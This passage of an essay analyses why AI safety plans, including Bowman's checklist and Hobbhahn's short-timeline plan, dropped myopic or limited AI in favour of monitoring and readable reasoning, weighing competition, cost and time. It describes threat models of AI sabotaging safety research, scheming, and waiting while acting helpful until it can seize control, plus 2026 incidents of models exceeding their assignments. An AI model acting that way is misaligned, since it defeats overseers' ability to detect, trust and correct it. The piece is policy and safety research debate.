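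*Putting up Bumpers*, Bowman's later essay for Anthropic, adds a concern about safety research rather than commerce. If a company's best models are inclined to sabotage its work, Bowman wrote, then even a company that recognises this will face "enormous opportunity costs" because it cannot trust its best tools. He also thought researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, so a company would have to choose between using models it did not fully understand and doing much less research.

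### The reasons Hobbhahn gave

Hobbhahn's employer sells no frontier model, but his assumptions in *What's the short timeline plan?* include competition. He limited any delay to three months and supposed that nobody would be willing to stop racing. He acknowledged that developers could use human-level AI for things other than building more powerful successors, but he set those options aside.

Hobbhahn also assumed that the first AI able to replace a leading researcher would be a language model with supporting software, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. This closely matches the agents that companies were starting to build. His plan therefore left out other kinds of systems before he ranked any safety measures.

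Cost alone does not explain his ranking, because he was willing to see costs double or more for the sake of readable reasoning, and a company that could afford that could also afford some myopic training. Time is a separate constraint, because money can't always shorten a delay. A company can buy more chips to handle a measure that doubles the computing needed, and finish on the same day. But if a measure needs two years of research before anyone can use it, the company can't finish that research during a three-month delay, however much it spends.

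Hobbhahn put fundamental research on oversight and on models' internal workings in his second layer because, with two or three years left, he considered it too risky to rely on solving the fundamentals first. He gave no separate reason for putting myopia there, but the same reasoning would apply, since nobody had shown how to make a leading agent myopic. Monitoring was much closer to ready. He noted that simple detectors that read a model's internal activity take so little compute that a company could run thousands at once.

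One commenter went further than Hobbhahn, saying that readable reasoning combined with monitoring would very likely be enough to ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research was not scheming successfully. Anyone who believes this has little reason to accept the drawbacks of myopia as well. This is the clearest support for the replacement explanation, though it comes from a commenter, not the author of a plan.

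### The comments under the two posts

Two comments make the competitive argument more bluntly than the plans do. The first, a reply to Bowman's checklist, appears to be by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely. Bowman had predicted that Anthropic would not trust early models with full access to its code, so human engineers' time would still limit much of its work. The commenter thought that refusing to trust AI in many domains would "likely be seen as unacceptable" and advised preparing to use it in those domains under safeguards designed to work even if the model tried to defeat them.

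The comment under Hobbhahn's post concerns built-in limits. Its author is Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied the brain, to judge by the research programme it links to. His argument runs as follows:

1. People become competent by using general intelligence to solve new problems and learn new skills.
2. The fastest way to build equally competent AI is to extend language models so that they do the same.
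3. Specialist systems need separate development for each field, and people have to step in when those systems meet a problem they cannot solve.
4. An AI with less agency and flexibility would therefore be much less capable. This loss is an "alignment tax", the price in performance, time or money of making AI safer.
5. Decision-makers in a race will refuse to pay a large tax.

Herd called the claim about the size of the tax essential to his argument but admitted he had not produced a satisfactory short case for it. The first three steps are plausible for a system that must do every kind of research, but weaker for a system with one job, such as finding security flaws, because a developer may need to do the specialist work only once.

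### Company staff and independent authors

An author's view of competition predicts their view of limits better than their place of work does. Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, because authors did not divide into independents who kept the limits and company staff who dropped them.

| Author | Employer or role | Treats the race as fixed? | Place of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, 2024 | Anthropic | Largely | One built-in limit, as a research topic |
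| Hobbhahn, 2025 | Independent testing organisation | Yes, by assumption | Myopia in the second layer |
| Herd, 2025 | Independent researcher | Yes | Expects companies to reject them |
| Commenter on the checklist | Apparently Redwood Research | Partly | Wants a legally enforced ceiling on capability |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Author of a proposal for regulation | No | Central |
| Bengio, 2025–26 | Non-profit, LawZero | Partly | Central at first, later combined with an agent |

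The sample is small, and several of these people read and cite one another. Not all companies rejected built-in limits. Google DeepMind developed MONA, and Microsoft's draft code would forbid its models from expanding their own goals. Even so, the pattern suggests that people with nothing to sell also abandoned limited AI.

Herd's profile shows how competition can affect a researcher with no product. He would stop the development of human-level AI if it were up to him, but he does not see how to persuade all of humanity to stop. He therefore works on alignment for "the types of AGI people are building", meaning general AI at about the human level. Competition led him to focus on how to align such AI instead of whether to build it, which left little room for limited AI.

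A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that it left out most of what governments could do, so it was in effect a plan for a world in which governments stay out and technical tools have to suffice. The commenter thought this was a reasonable case to plan for but suggested writing another plan that relied on government, and Hobbhahn welcomed the idea. Limits that depend on law could have ranked much higher in such a plan.

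### Results from experiments and from ordinary training

Experiments cannot explain why Bowman and Hobbhahn gave limits so little weight, because the most relevant results came after their two plans, and several were favourable to limits. DeepMind's MONA and DeepSeek's discouraging report on step rewards both appeared later in January 2025, and the evidence on filtering followed that summer. OpenAI had success with marking steps in mathematics in 2023, but that work concerned accuracy more than safety.

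Ordinary training may have had more influence, by making the original danger look smaller. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*), Karnofsky said he had put too much weight on a forecast that companies would give an AI an open-ended instruction such as "make me money", allow it a long time and reward it for the result. That would have taught the AI the benefits of gathering power and deceiving people.

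Instead, companies mostly used shorter tasks with results they could check, many of them in programming and AI research. Karnofsky explained that developers naturally prefer such tasks and that the approach had taken them further than he expected. It also suited companies that wanted to automate their own work.

He compared this with natural selection, which in effect gave people about 80 years to pursue an open-ended goal and rewarded whatever worked. A model trained to write code has been trained more like someone who has spent a whole career as a software engineer. That person might learn some office politics and occasional cheating, but would have little reason to learn how to take over the world.

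If Karnofsky is right, ordinary training provided part of what he had hoped to get from limited systems, because its tasks were fairly short and narrow, for convenience rather than safety. This would be a good reason to give deliberate myopia a lower priority. But he was not confident that the pattern would last, and he expected tasks to grow longer, perhaps to days. He also made this observation two years after leaving limited AI out of his playbook, so it cannot be why he originally left it out.

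The hacking incidents of 2026 fit his account in one respect, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks. But training on short tasks had not taught the models to respect the limits of their assignments.

### How competition became part of the argument

Competition and argument are hard to separate here because one of the leading arguments against limited AI was a prediction about competition. Gwern argued that owners would replace tools with agents because agents would perform better. Herd similarly moves from a claim about performance to a claim about what companies in a race will do.

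The conclusion follows only if both claims are true. Without a race, a company could accept the slower progress that limits caused, and even in a race it could keep the limits and stay competitive if they reduced performance by almost nothing. So evidence that developers are racing does not show that limits were bound to lose unless the performance loss is also large, and researchers have measured that loss least.

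*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, considers a plan in which an expert AI scientist comes first and agents enter widespread, high-stakes use only later. The post expects no "buffer" between these two stages, because many competing developers in many countries are building and releasing AI, which makes improvement gradual and uneven. People might recognise the arrival of human-level AI only afterwards, as they do with the start of a recession.

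Karnofsky's limited systems were supposed to work during such a buffer, helping to make more powerful AI safe before anyone released it. Without that buffer, a planner has to make agents safe while people are already using them. The period in which limited AI was meant to be most useful is then gone, even if every limit works as intended.

### Rivals who do not want limits

In 2025, Karnofsky thought that too many AI developers did not believe in the risks, or were willing to accept them, and that these developers would be pleased if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore rejected the common description of the AI race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to do so alone. Even if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly.

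The difference matters for limited AI. Suppose two companies each decide whether to limit their systems, with the following invented values for each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to a company that fears AI | Value to a company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit their AI | 3 | 2 |
| Only this company limits its AI | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other company limits its AI | 4 | 5 |
| Neither limits its AI | 1 | 3 |

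Each company does better without limits, whatever the other does. Two companies that fear the danger would therefore each end up with a payoff of 1, although an agreement could give each of them 3. But a company that sees no danger would lower its payoff from 3 to 2 by signing, so it has no reason to agree. A law could still require it to accept limits, or researchers could reduce the disadvantages of limits until it no longer minds them.

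Karnofsky wanted Anthropic to develop practical safety measures that other companies would copy, and he believed that giving up a little competitiveness could make AI much safer. This approach rules out limits that would make a company much less competitive, whether or not they would work. He also said that reaching a truly low level of risk would require government policy, because everyone would have to follow the same rules.

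His judgement of rival companies may be biased, because he worked at Anthropic and his wife was one of its founders, which gave him a large financial stake in its success. He also gave no figure for how many developers really see no need for caution.

Rules can build in the same competitive pressure. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky suggested that a standard might let a company build a dangerous system if it could show either that the system was safe or that somebody else was about to build one. Wiblin objected that the most reckless developer could then lead all the others into danger. Karnofsky agreed this was a real concern but thought the alternatives had problems too.

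### Rejected as unsafe or rejected as uncompetitive

The record contains much more evidence that limited AI moved down the list because people thought rivals would not accept limits than because they thought limits would not make AI safe.

Neither Bowman nor Hobbhahn argued that a myopic or narrow system would be dangerous. Bowman objected to an in-house research assistant because of the position it would leave the company in, and Hobbhahn wanted developers to make their models more myopic. Both also required safeguards such as containment and monitoring. A sufficiently capable AI might defeat those safeguards too, so if Bowman and Hobbhahn had concluded that limits in general do not work, they should have given up on them as well.

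Some readers doubted that limits could make AI safe. In commentary that a reader copied under the checklist, Zvi Mowshowitz questioned whether any AI could be both harmless and useful for work that requires intelligence. In another discussion, a commenter distinguished safety from alignment. Having a person approve an AI's actions makes it safer but doesn't give it good aims, and approval helps less once the AI is smarter than the person. Keeping an AI ignorant of its situation can make it worse at doing good, because it needs to understand the world to do so.

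These are sound objections to limits as a permanent solution, but they matter less for Karnofsky's proposal, which applied limits temporarily to systems not far above human ability.

The claim that rivals will not accept limits is also only partly true. Companies loosened several limits that customers would notice, such as requests for permission. But after the incidents of 2026, OpenAI took its frontier training offline, and Anthropic imposed similar restrictions. Leading developers were therefore willing to bear substantial costs for limits that applied during training and left the finished product free to act. They have been much less willing to sell a product that does less.

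### The case for dropping limited AI

The best defence of the later plans is that other companies were going to build agents anyway, and a single company that limited its own systems would not have stopped them. That company would have had less money, less influence over regulation and less access to the systems whose dangers most needed study. Research on monitoring agents, by contrast, could help every developer.

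A weak safety measure can reduce total risk more than a strong one if more developers adopt it. Suppose five developers each contribute a fifth of the total risk. A strict limit removes 90% of the risk from any developer that adopts it, but only one does, so the total falls by 18%. A cheap monitor removes only 30%, but all five adopt it, so the total falls by 30%. The limit would do better if just two developers adopted it, because the total would then fall by 36%.

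Monitoring is also quicker to put in place. A company that has only months can add monitors to the models it already has, while most built-in limits require new training and, for myopia, new research. If powerful AI arrives as quickly as Hobbhahn expected, a measure that works moderately well immediately may be more useful than a better one that is not ready.

Finally, unlimited systems may be much better at the safety research that Karnofsky wanted limited systems to do. Hobbhahn imagined a model that could do 100 years of human safety research in less than a year. A limited model that worked a tenth as fast would do only about ten years' worth in that time. That would be a large loss if the unlimited model is trustworthy.

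### The case for keeping it

That last comparison leaves out whether the company can trust the results. A hundred years of research from a model that might be sabotaging the work could be less useful than ten years from a model with no reason to sabotage it. The company could also use both, with the limited system checking some of the more capable one's work, as Karnofsky proposed in 2022.

The commercial objection is also weaker than it looks, because Karnofsky wanted limited systems mainly for work inside the company. In Hobbhahn's own scenario, the most advanced models are not released to the public and are used largely for safety research. A company in that position could sell agents and still build a limited system for its most sensitive jobs. It would have to pay for both, but the limited system would not have to compete in the market.

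Myopia also addresses a danger that detection handles badly. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI seeking control might be to stay helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, and to act only once they could no longer stop it. Monitoring its behaviour would reveal nothing before then, and he doubted that signs from its internal activity would be convincing without any bad behaviour. He had argued in 2022 that myopia would remove the AI's reason to wait. The later plans offer better detection, which addresses the danger less directly.

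A short-sighted system can still be useful for long projects. Suppose someone wants to build a billion-dollar business legally and ethically but cannot work out how. They ask an AI that optimises only for the reward for the next step it proposes, and that is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise a good step without being able to invent one, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that advance the business. However, critics of process-based training pointed out that a reviewer may lack the context to recognise a good step.

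The measures that replaced limits may be vulnerable to the same competition. Hobbhahn asked developers to give low priority to methods that let models reason without writing out their thinking, such as Meta's Coconut. A commenter predicted that something like Coconut would eventually perform much better than written reasoning. If so, keeping reasoning readable will increasingly hold back performance, and competing companies will have the same motive to abandon it.

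Competition may even be a reason for charities and governments to fund limited AI. Karnofsky said in 2023 that he was less excited about alignment research that companies would need in order to sell their products, because it would happen anyway. By that standard, a safety measure that companies neglect for commercial reasons deserves more outside support. Their money could pay for tests of how much the limits reduce performance on demanding work, which neither the critics nor the defenders of limited AI have established.

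The case for dropping the option is therefore strongest for a leading company that has only a few months and cannot change what its rivals do, which is almost exactly the company Hobbhahn wrote for. The case is much weaker for funders, governments and researchers who had several years after 2022 to develop an alternative.
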